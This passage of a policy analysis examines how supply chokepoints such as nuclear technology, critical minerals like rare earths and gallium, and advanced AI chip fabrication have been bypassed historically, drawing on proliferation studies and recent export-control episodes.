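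Khan then became a supplier himself. His network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen and workshops in several countries. A successful bypass can therefore create a new supplier for other outsiders. In October 2003, after American and British intelligence had watched the network for years, the authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya renounced its programme two months later. It had spent heavily and acquired crates of components but never had a working enrichment plant, so buying the parts was evidently not enough.

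Part of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1980s relied on an enrichment technique that the United States had abandoned as wasteful after the Second World War, and hardly anyone was looking for it. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but missed the rest, and they learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspections and sanctions then ended it. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, partly because they mistakenly believed it had restarted the programme. Holders can therefore also do great damage by acting on a false belief that a state has bypassed their controls.

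Early detection of North Korea's violations did not stop it from building a bomb. Inspectors found in 1992 that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. A deal with the United States froze its reactor in 1994 but broke down in 2002. North Korea left the NPT the next year and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after the first warning. Force was unattractive because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. North Korea also had its own uranium and its own reactor by then, so suppliers could withhold little that it needed.

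### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran stayed in the NPT and built up its stock largely under inspection. A 2015 agreement limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, as Arab News notes in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limit. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. That smaller stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities, and Iran has already done 97 per cent of the work needed to make it weapon-grade.

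On that day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled it in November, on the day the agency's board adopted a resolution demanding information about the uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

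Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr power reactor but not to the bombed sites. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency could not say in a report of 13 November 2026 where the 440.9 kilograms or the 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium were. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* had earlier reported that the agency and Western powers believed most of the 60 per cent uranium was intact. Diplomats think much of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance early in the year.

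There may also be an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

The strikes changed both sides of the response margin. With fewer centrifuges, Iran probably needs longer to finish enriching its uranium. But before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily and had a good chance of noticing if Iran moved its 60 per cent stock. Holders now depend on satellites and spies, so detection may take much longer. Nobody outside Iran can say whether the margin has grown or shrunk. Inspectors had lost some knowledge even before the war, because Iran had kept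 them out of its centrifuge workshops from February 2021, and the agency could not say how many machines Iran had made.

Diplomatic pressure has not restored access. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The board last did so in 2006, and the Council then imposed a series of sanctions. Action is unlikely now, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), because Russia and China voted against the report and either can veto a resolution. Iran's president has offered inspections as part of a wider settlement. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argues that the agency cannot demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, and says Iran built sites underground because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without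 condemning strikes* (2026). His account is self-serving, but threats do give a state a reason to put its plants where holders can neither bomb nor easily watch them.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Supply controls are only one possible reason that just nine states have nuclear weapons today. Many governments may never have wanted the bomb, others have an ally that would defend them, and some fear attack or sanctions. Political scientists have tried to separate these influences by comparing many countries over time.

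In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Singh and Way followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate what made a country more likely to explore, seriously pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. Countries with lasting rivalries and frequent military disputes were more likely to do so, and those allied with a great power were less likely. Economic development made poorer countries more likely to seek or acquire weapons, but the effect weakened or reversed among richer ones, which suggests that poor states often lack the means to build weapons, while rich ones often don't want them. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Jo and Gartzke analysed starting a weapons programme separately from possessing weapons. Security threats mattered for both, while technical capability mattered mainly for starting a programme.

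Using similar statistics and a study of South Korea, Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, found that states with a guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire the bomb. South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. The United States threatened to withdraw its support if the work went on, and pressed South Korea to give up plans to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The guarantee and the refusal of supply worked together, so the case cannot show how well either would have worked alone.

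Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, compiled the cases in which one state gave another especially sensitive help, such as bomb-grade material or assistance with an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Recipients were much more likely to acquire weapons. This is what one would expect if chokepoints matter, but states that want a bomb also look hardest for such help, so the effect of the help itself is hard to isolate.

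The effect of ordinary civil assistance is more disputed. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries receiving more assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly when they faced military threats. Miller disagreed in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), arguing that energy programmes give a state useful skills but also make a weapons effort easier to notice and leave the state with more to lose from sanctions. Dependence on suppliers can thus restrain a government even after it has learned enough to manage without them.

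The threat of sanctions may also work better than the visible cases suggest. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that governments that depend on the United States usually never start a weapons programme, or give it up before they are sanctioned. The United States therefore imposes sanctions only where the threat has failed, mostly on governments that depend on it least. The same reasoning applies to refused sales. A failure such as North Korea's bomb is easy to see, but a programme that a government never proposed because it expected a refusal leaves little trace.

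The evidence that force works is mixed. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluded from Iraqi sources that the raid turned a hesitant weapons effort into a determined secret one. Syria, by contrast, does not appear to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. A strike can remove a plant quickly, but it may also make the state want a weapon more. Which effect is larger probably depends on how committed the state already was.

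None of the statistical results is very reliable, since only ten states have ever built a bomb. Bell (2016) re-examined the proposed causes in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* and found that many no longer appeared important once he varied the other factors in the model, and that they predicted new cases poorly. Researchers also disagree about when some programmes began, because governments hid them.

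The time states take to build a bomb may reveal more about a chokepoint than the number that succeed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated in *Botching the Bomb* (2012) that all seven states that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, three succeeded, and these took about seventeen years. Projects slowed as suppliers tightened their rules, even though the science had become better known. But Hymans mostly blames bad management, since many of the later projects were under rulers who bullied their scientists and appointed loyal followers. Controls could have made this worse, because a badly run project has more trouble replacing a part it cannot buy.

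Low demand for nuclear weapons probably kept most states from trying to build them, and controls probably delayed many of those that did try. Delay was often valuable. Brazil, Argentina and South Korea changed course while their programmes were still incomplete, after a change of government or under pressure from an ally. Supply controls did not stop governments that kept pursuing weapons for decades, as in Pakistan and North Korea. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and a similar record would be catastrophic for controls meant to prevent an irreversible step that only one party has to take.

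### Centrifuges and lasers

The point of control has moved several times. When ore proved plentiful, holders turned to controlling enrichment and reprocessing plants, and when Pakistan bought its plant in pieces, they moved to controlling components. The centrifuge has weakened each of these controls.

The United States enriched most of its early bomb uranium by gaseous diffusion, which used roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity per unit of separative work. Modern centrifuges use 100 to 150, according to Holdren. To fuel one large reactor, a diffusion plant would draw about 40 megawatts and a centrifuge plant about 2. A centrifuge plant sized for a few bombs a year would draw even less, and would fit inside an ordinary-looking industrial building or a tunnel. Centrifuges also hold little uranium, so operators can change the level of enrichment fairly quickly. Centrifuges have therefore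 shortened the time an outsider needs to make bomb material and made the work harder to detect.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that export controls can no longer be the main way to prevent nuclear proliferation. He studied past centrifuge programmes and found that small teams with modest equipment had often built adequate machines within a few years. In his view, many countries could do this without foreign parts, so governments should concentrate on whether states want the bomb at all.

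Some of the historical evidence suggests that this conclusion is too strong. Iran bought centrifuge drawings from the Khan network in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade until 2006, and Libya never managed it. A good workshop may be able to build a simple centrifuge, but an enrichment plant needs thousands of them running together for months. Both countries, however, had weak industry or poor organization. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands lack nuclear weapons because they have chosen not to build them. They already have commercial enrichment plants, so refusing to sell centrifuge parts to states like them would hardly matter.

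Laser enrichment, which uses light to single out one form of uranium, might weaken control further. Snyder (2016) warned in *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* that a laser plant could be smaller than a centrifuge plant of the same capacity, and that much of the relevant expertise exists outside the nuclear industry. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the NRC to assess proliferation risk whenever it licensed an enrichment plant. The NRC refused, and in 2012 it licensed a commercial laser plant in North Carolina. The developer never built it but has since applied to build one in Kentucky.

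Laser enrichment has disappointed its supporters for half a century, and many countries that tried it gave up. A commercial success would show other governments that the method works, which might be the most useful thing they could learn about it. Small experiments are already hard to detect. In 2000, South Korean scientists used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, far too little for a weapon, and the IAEA found out only when South Korea told it four years later.

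## Minerals and specialty materials, and how past monopolies eroded

Uranium ore proved too common to monopolise, and so are most minerals that governments now call critical. Gallium, a metal used in radar, lasers and some chips, occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. In *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, Schnebele (2026) estimates that the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium. World production is only about 900 tonnes a year, 99 per cent of it from China. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped extracting gallium between 2013 and 2016. China's dominance depends on its refineries, since many other countries have the ore.

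### Why refining is scarcer than ore

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Four of them go into the strong permanent magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and weapons: neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium. The International Energy Agency, or IEA (a different body from the IAEA), says rare earths are relatively plentiful in the Earth's crust but hard to separate from each other.

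A refiner separates rare earths by dissolving the ore in acid and mixing the solution with an oily solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. Suppose each mixing multiplies the ratio of neodymium to praseodymium by 1.5. A solution that began with equal amounts would reach about 985 to 1 after 17 rounds (1.5^17). A real plant needs many more rounds, because the refiner also wants pure praseodymium and has other elements to separate. The liquids may pass through hundreds of tanks. Operators have to keep all the tanks in balance and dispose of acid, toxic sludge and often radioactive thorium and uranium from the ore.

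The principle is public, but much of the practical knowledge is not. The IEA says the gaps outside China include data on how the elements divide between the two liquids, and that key equipment can take several years to arrive. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91 per cent and made 94 per cent of the magnets, up from about half in 2005.

A new mine in another country gives an outsider little independence if the ore still has to go to China for refining. In its 2026 review of critical minerals, the IEA estimates that by 2035 refineries outside China will be able to treat only about two-thirds of the rare earths mined outside China, and planned magnet plants could use only a third. Across minerals, a refinery outside the dominant country costs 20 to 150 per cent more to build, sometimes more than that, and about 50 per cent more to run.

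### Four monopolies

Nitrate is the classic example of a material whose blockade led to a substitute. Armies needed it for explosives and farmers for fertilizer. Natural nitrate came from the Atacama desert, and in the 1890s Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the nitrogen the world used. According to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate* (2014), an article in an encyclopedia of the First World War, Chile's share was over half in 1913, and Germany's exclusion from the nitrate market sped up German production of synthetic nitrate.

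The British navy cut Germany's sea route to Chilean nitrate in August 1914, although Chile itself never refused to sell. By then German chemists had already developed most of what they needed to replace it. Fritz Haber had made ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air in 1909, and Carl Bosch had turned the method into an industrial process by September 1913. To make explosives, Germany also had to convert the ammonia to nitric acid, and Wilhelm Ostwald had a method for this. A German plant was doing it in volume by May 1915, nine months after the blockade began. 1914-1918-online repeats a claim that Germany would otherwise have lost the war by 1915 because of a munitions shortage.

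Chile's exporters survived much longer. After the war Germany, Britain and Norway made more synthetic nitrate and drove down the price, as *Nitrate Industry* recounts. An American family firm slowed the decline by finding cheaper ways to refine poor ore, but world demand for natural nitrate collapsed after 1930. The state with the most urgent need had escaped the monopoly about fifteen years before that collapse, so a holder that judges its position by its market share may notice the loss far too late.

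In 1941 the United States made less than 10,000 tons of synthetic rubber and bought nearly all its natural rubber from Southeast Asia, which grew about 90 per cent of the world's supply. By March 1942 Japan had overrun Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and the United States had roughly a year's supply in stock. The government paid for dozens of synthetic rubber plants, and rival companies pooled their patents and recipes. In 1944 the plants made more than 700,000 tons, about as much rubber as the country had used in a normal year before the war.

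The stock would not have lasted that long at the usual rate of use. A 1942 inquiry led by Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American atomic energy plan to the United Nations, recommended nationwide petrol rationing, mainly to save tyres. The Americans also knew the project could succeed, because German firms had been making a similar rubber since the 1930s. Heavy tyres still needed some natural rubber, though, and aircraft tyres need it today.

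Britain had already weakened its own position in rubber in peacetime. In 1922, when its colonies grew most of the world's supply, it restricted their exports to raise the price. Growers in the Dutch East Indies responded by planting more, and Britain gave up the scheme in 1928.

The dominant supplier of industrial diamonds was a company, De Beers, which with its partners sold some 80 to 90 per cent of the world's rough diamonds in the mid-twentieth century. Factories needed the lower grades to cut and grind hard metal. The Second World War had heightened American officials' and manufacturers' fear of a shortage, and this fear prompted efforts to make diamonds synthetically. General Electric began a dedicated project in 1951, made diamonds from carbon under enormous pressure in December 1954, and was selling them by 1957. De Beers soon made its own, and nearly all industrial diamonds are now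 synthetic.

The project took six years, but chemists had been failing to make diamonds since at least the 1880s. Anyone estimating the bypass time from that record in 1950 would probably have guessed decades. In jewellery, the bypass did take decades, partly because buyers wanted mined stones.

China's rare-earth restrictions of 2010 had more mixed results. China mined about 97 per cent of the world's rare earths when it cut its export quota by about 40 per cent that year. In September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near disputed islands, and shipments to Japan stopped for about two months, although China denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the trawler's captain within three weeks. Prices of many rare earths rose tenfold or more by mid-2011, then lost most of that gain over the next two years.

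The political scientists Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes (2021) chose the episode for *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* because it looked like a best case for effective sanctions. They found that market adjustments kept the cost to the target low, and argue that estimates of a sanction's cost are unreliable if they ignore how the market works. Some Chinese exporters kept selling by smuggling, and others added a little of another metal so that the quota on pure rare earths did not apply. Oil refiners found they could use less lanthanum in their catalysts. Japan lent money to Lynas, an Australian company, whose separation plant in Malaysia began production in early 2013. Japan also worked with its manufacturers to reduce their use of rare earths, and the IEA reports that Japanese demand fell to 30 per cent below the 2010 level.

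*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, an economic study of the same episode, finds that cutting off foreign manufacturers can lead them to develop new technology, and that this response may even be strong enough to leave them better off.

But the adjustment left China's refining lead largely intact. When prices fell, the main American producer, Molycorp, went bankrupt. Lynas at first separated mostly the lighter rare earths and did not sell separated dysprosium until 2025, when it became the first company outside China to do so commercially. Gholz and Hughes explain well why one embargo achieved so little. The same cheap adjustments also removed the reason to build a full replacement, so China could use its position again fifteen years later.

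### Why few materials are essential in every use

Mancur Olson developed his view of wartime substitutes partly from the bombing of Germany, a case described in a column on the economics site VoxEU. Allied analysts considered ball bearings essential to German arms production. Between August and October 1943, American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that provided about half of Germany's ball-bearing capacity, losing many aircraft and crews. The raids had almost no effect on German war production. Many German machines used ball bearings where plain ones would do, so manufacturers switched those machines to plain bearings and saved the ball bearings for the rest. Meanwhile, the government moved workers and capital into new factories that were harder to bomb.

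In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), Olson applied the idea to food. Britain imported nearly two-thirds of its calories before the Second World War. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to half the rate of the war's first nine months, yet calorie consumption per person stayed about constant. Olson reasoned that a rich country uses any commodity for many purposes, some vital and some trivial, and gives up the trivial ones first. Only some uses of a material are essential, so it makes little sense to call the material itself essential.

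A country that loses most of its supply of a mineral can reserve what remains for essential uses, which makes restraint harder to enforce. Suppose a country needs only 5 per cent of its usual gallium supply for essential uses. If the holders block 90 per cent of that supply, it still has twice what it needs. A government determined to take a forbidden step will treat that step as an essential use, so phone makers and hospitals will run short long before the forbidden project does.

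Olson expected economic warfare to work when a country was too poor to have many inessential uses to cut, or when the interruption of supply was nearly complete. Germany lost access to Romania's oilfields in August 1944 and then depended on synthetic fuel plants. Repeated bombing had pushed their output below what the country consumed, and by December the German army was planning an offensive around capturing Allied fuel. To create this shortage, the Allies had to destroy the substitute, which a holder that only refuses to sell cannot do.

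### How outsiders make up a shortfall

An outsider's first sources of relief are stockpiles and leakage, in which the material arrives through a third country, with or without the knowledge of that country's government. After China banned antimony exports to the United States in December 2024, American imports rose sharply from Thailand and Mexico, which mine little antimony themselves. The holder can stop some leakage by making every buyer name the final user, but it then has to check what thousands of foreign companies do.

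Companies can often use less of a material for the same purpose within months, because they already know where they waste it. Substitution takes longer when engineers have to redesign and test a product. Recycling helps quickly where factories produce a lot of scrap, as American makers of germanium lenses do. Old products yield less. Most electric cars with rare-earth magnets, for example, are still on the road. The IEA puts the average recycling rate for key energy minerals at about 10 per cent and expects it to reach nearly 20 per cent by 2040.

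New supply is the slowest remedy but the only one that can replace the holder completely. Quicker remedies keep the outsider going until the new plant opens. Suppose a country uses 100 units of a metal a year and buys 90 from a holder that suddenly refuses to sell. It still gets 10 units elsewhere. Thrift and substitution reduce its needs to 70, while recycling provides 10 and leakage 20. A stockpile of 90 would cover the remaining shortfall of 30 units a year for three years. An estimate based only on the 90 lost units would have the stockpile run out after one year.

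### Gallium, germanium and other chip materials

China began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a total ban could cost the American economy about $3.4 billion. *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026) examines what happened.

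American gallium consumption fell from 19.7 tonnes in 2022 to 17.8 tonnes in 2023, then recovered to about 19 tonnes in 2025 under a full ban. Imports of finished gallium arsenide wafers, discs used to make some chips, fell by about three-quarters by weight between 2022 and 2025. American companies made up for this by more than doubling their gallium metal imports from 2024 to 2025 and producing more wafers themselves. China's share of American gallium metal imports fell from 55 per cent in 2016–19 to 18 per cent in 2021–24, as buyers turned to Canada, Japan and Germany.

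China did make gallium more expensive. According to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), the price inside China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. By Schnebele's figures, American importers paid an average of $365 a kilogram in 2023 and $580 in 2025. By spring 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. But even at $580 a kilogram, a year of American consumption costs only about $11 million, and a military programme could easily pay many times that.

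Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that China failed to gain lasting leverage, but the United States is less independent than its import figures suggest. Canada, Japan and Germany refine gallium to high purity, but nearly all the raw metal comes from China, so much of what they sell probably originated there. The ban applied only to the United States, so it mostly tested whether Chinese gallium could still get there through other countries. A ban on all buyers would test whether other countries could restart production. Schnebele estimates that plants outside China could make about 120 tonnes a year, most of it at sites that now produce nothing. That is six times American consumption but only about an eighth of the world's.

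The evidence on germanium is weaker. China produces only about 60 per cent of it, and nobody publishes figures for American consumption. Imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025. Kumar and Kotasthane think American users got by on stockpiles, recycling and larger imports of germanium dioxide, which seems likely but is hard to check. Prices outside China more than doubled between January 2023 and January 2026.

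Supplies of other chip materials have been threatened in similar ways. In 2019 Japan tightened licensing for three chemicals that South Korean chip and screen makers bought mostly from Japanese firms. Korean companies soon learned to make one of them, very pure hydrogen fluoride, but they still buy most of their advanced photoresist from Japan. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, and its recipe is much harder to copy. Ukraine purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon until Russia's invasion in 2022 closed its two main plants. Prices soared, but chipmakers had stocks and found other suppliers.

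High-purity quartz is unusual because the ore itself is rare. Manufacturers melt silicon for chips in quartz crucibles, and impurities from the crucible would spoil the silicon crystal. By common estimates, 70 to 90 per cent of the quartz pure enough for this comes from mines around Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks and chip production continued. The interruption was too short to show how long it would take to replace their quartz. Crucible makers can use synthetic quartz at a higher price, and China announced in 2025 that it had found suitable deposits of its own. Quartz adds so little to the price of a chip that few companies have had reason to seek alternatives, so replacing the mines' supply may take less time than their market share suggests.

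### The rare-earth controls of 2025 and the truce

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Some carmakers in Europe and the United States cut production or closed plants for a time. China then granted more licences, and exports recovered over the following months.

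China went much further in October, when it added five more elements to its export controls and announced that foreign companies would need a licence to trade parts made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese refining technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. That figure is the value of goods whose makers need rare earths, not a forecast of losses, and Olson would have expected manufacturers to find ways to keep making many of those goods.

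Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed on a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States halved one of its tariffs and postponed a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until November 2026.

On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of the October rules was due to end, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). Later that month it extended the pause on the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January. According to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), exporters still need licences and may not sell to American military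 users. The April 2025 licensing rules also remain in force (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

The truce has not restored normal trade. 24tv.ua's *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026) cites customs data showing that China's rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20 per cent below their 2022–24 average. In The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), a former American official says that some in the government think China has promised more than it has delivered. In the spring, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China.

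### Concessions in months, restraint for decades

China's success in 2025 is good evidence that mineral monopolies can do harm even if markets eventually adjust. Carmakers had only weeks, far less than the years markets needed. The United States made concessions on tariffs and its own export rules within seven months of the first licences. Rare earths were not its only reason, since it also wanted China to buy soybeans and remove tariffs.

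A holder seeking concessions can resume sales once the outsider agrees to a deal, but one seeking restraint must keep refusing for as long as the forbidden step remains possible, which gives the outsider time to work on a bypass. Governments of advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals in 2025, more than four times as much as in 2023, according to the IEA, although they have paid out much less. The US Defense Department bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials in July 2025 and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to open a large magnet plant in 2028.

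Better detection would hardly help a monopoly holder. Mining companies already announce their refineries years in advance, but China has no lawful way to stop Australia from building one. It can flood the market to make the new plant unprofitable, and low prices helped ruin Molycorp. A guaranteed minimum price makes that tactic much less effective. The IEA puts the cost of a diversified supply of magnet rare earths at about $60 billion over ten years, and calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car. A group of rich countries could afford this if they stayed worried enough to keep paying.

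A monopoly holder might keep most customers from financing a rival by keeping prices low and refusing only a few dangerous buyers. China's ban on sales to American military users roughly follows this approach. But a magnet maker can sell the same magnet to a car company or a missile company, and the holder would have to trace the material through several countries to know which one bought it. The refused buyers would need only small amounts, which they could get by paying a trader to buy a little more than usual.

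Stockpiles also weaken a holder's control. The IEA estimates that countries outside China could together keep a year's worth of their exposed rare-earth imports for about $200 million a year. If the cost rose in proportion, ten years' worth would cost about $2 billion a year. A holder can slow stockpiling if it acts before the outsider has finished buying. For example, China's gallium licences required a committed final user, which USGS says made it difficult to rebuild stocks abroad.

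Kumar and Kotasthane distinguish monopolies that rest on low prices, which a few years of high prices will end, from those that rest on skills nobody else has. China's hold on gallium rests on low prices. Heavy rare earths and their magnets lie in between, and there China's control over equipment and know-how might support a pause of five or ten years. These cases suggest that control of a mineral is unlikely to enforce restraint for several decades against a rich country determined to do without the holder's supply.

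| Case | Holder's share | Shock | Main bypass | Bypass time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | Over half of the world's nitrogen in 1913 | British blockade of Germany, 1914 | Synthetic ammonia and nitric acid | 9 months from the blockade; 6 years from Haber's first apparatus |
| Natural rubber | About 90 per cent from Southeast Asia | Japanese conquest, 1942 | Synthetic rubber, with rationing and stocks | 2 to 3 years |
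| Industrial diamonds | 80 to 90 per cent of rough diamonds | Fear of wartime shortage | Synthesis under high pressure | 6 years from the start of General Electric's project, after some 70 years of failed attempts |
| Rare earths, 2010 | About 97 per cent of mining | Export quotas and halted shipments to Japan | Thrift, leakage and the Lynas plant | 2 to 3 years for light rare earths; 15 years for the first commercial dysprosium |
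| Gallium | 99 per cent of raw metal | Licensing in 2023, ban on sales to the United States in 2024 | Purchases through other countries | Within months for American buyers; no large source of raw metal outside China yet |
| Rare earths, 2025 | 91 per cent of refining, 94 per cent of magnets | Licensing of seven elements | New refineries and magnet plants | About 3 years for one large plant; planned magnet output still far below demand in 2035 |

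## Leading-edge chip fabrication

The mineral monopolies that held up best depended on skills that other countries lacked, and advanced chipmaking depends on such skills at almost every stage. The most capable AI systems run on AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organization Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of them by late 2025. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Holders of this supply might be able to decide who trains very large AI models, and so delay unrestricted superintelligence.

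### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Production begins with a design, usually from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei. A fabrication plant then builds the design in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto photoresist to guide the etching that follows. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that ASML makes about 70 a year and that each costs roughly $200 million to $300 million.

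Fewer than 20 plants worldwide make cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from the commercial data firm WireScreen, puts Taiwan's share of 2025 production at about 90 per cent, South Korea's at 6, the United States' at 3 and China's at 1. These figures are rough, but other accounts agree that Taiwan's TSMC is dominant.

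A processor is of little use without memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips, and three companies make most of it. A packaging plant, usually TSMC's, mounts the memory and the processor on a shared, finely wired base. Other companies build the finished chips into servers for data centres.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
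| EUV lithography machines | ASML | The whole market, about 70 machines a year |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | About 90 per cent in Taiwan; fewer than 20 plants worldwide |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Most of the world's supply |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Four American chip designers used over 90 per cent of capacity in 2025 |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Nvidia had over 66 per cent of AI computing capacity in late 2025 |
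| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71 per cent of AI compute in late 2025 |

An outsider who wants to make AI chips needs all of the first four stages, so ASML can block it by refusing to sell, even if a memory maker would agree. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States can therefore each block an outsider at some stage. Memory is the main exception, because all three manufacturers would have to refuse.

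Refusing to supply also harms ordinary customers more at some stages than at others. Leading-edge wafers go into smartphones as well as AI chips. Epoch AI notes that HBM and advanced packaging go almost entirely into AI, so holders could restrict them without cutting off phone makers. But HBM is already so scarce that major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and buyers that desperate would also pay a new supplier.

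### Why EUV lithography is hard to copy

Older lithography machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can draw much finer lines, but air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a near-vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of EUV light. After ten mirrors about 3 per cent is left (0.7¹⁰), so the machine needs an extremely bright source. ASML produces the light by firing a powerful laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and it has to keep the tin from spoiling the mirrors.

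Each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, according to the Korea Herald. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors, which take months to produce and align. The masks that carry the pattern, the films that protect them and the photoresist must all suit the machine. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the newspaper that getting all of this to work together takes decades of know-how. Stolen drawings would not supply most of that know-how. Nikon and Canon once dominated lithography but never mastered EUV.

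China has nonetheless built a prototype EUV machine. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that a team in Shenzhen finished the prototype in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers and parts from second-hand machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Ahn considers mass production within the next decade unlikely.

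The EUV light source that the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited in October 2026 is far weaker than ASML's. The company says it produces more than 15 watts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, whereas ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts in 2018 and 2019. The gap is probably wider than these figures suggest, because Langdao Silex seems to have measured its light where it forms, while ASML measures what remains further along its path. Langdao Silex would need another three to five years to bring the source to market.

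The United States began pressing the Netherlands to block EUV sales to China in 2018. If Chinese machines produce their first working chips in 2030, China will have taken at least twelve years to get around the restriction, a long time compared with most of the mineral cases. Volume production will take longer still. But ASML's chief executive said in 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to reach a stage that the Shenzhen team had apparently already reached. Groves similarly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need to build an atomic bomb.

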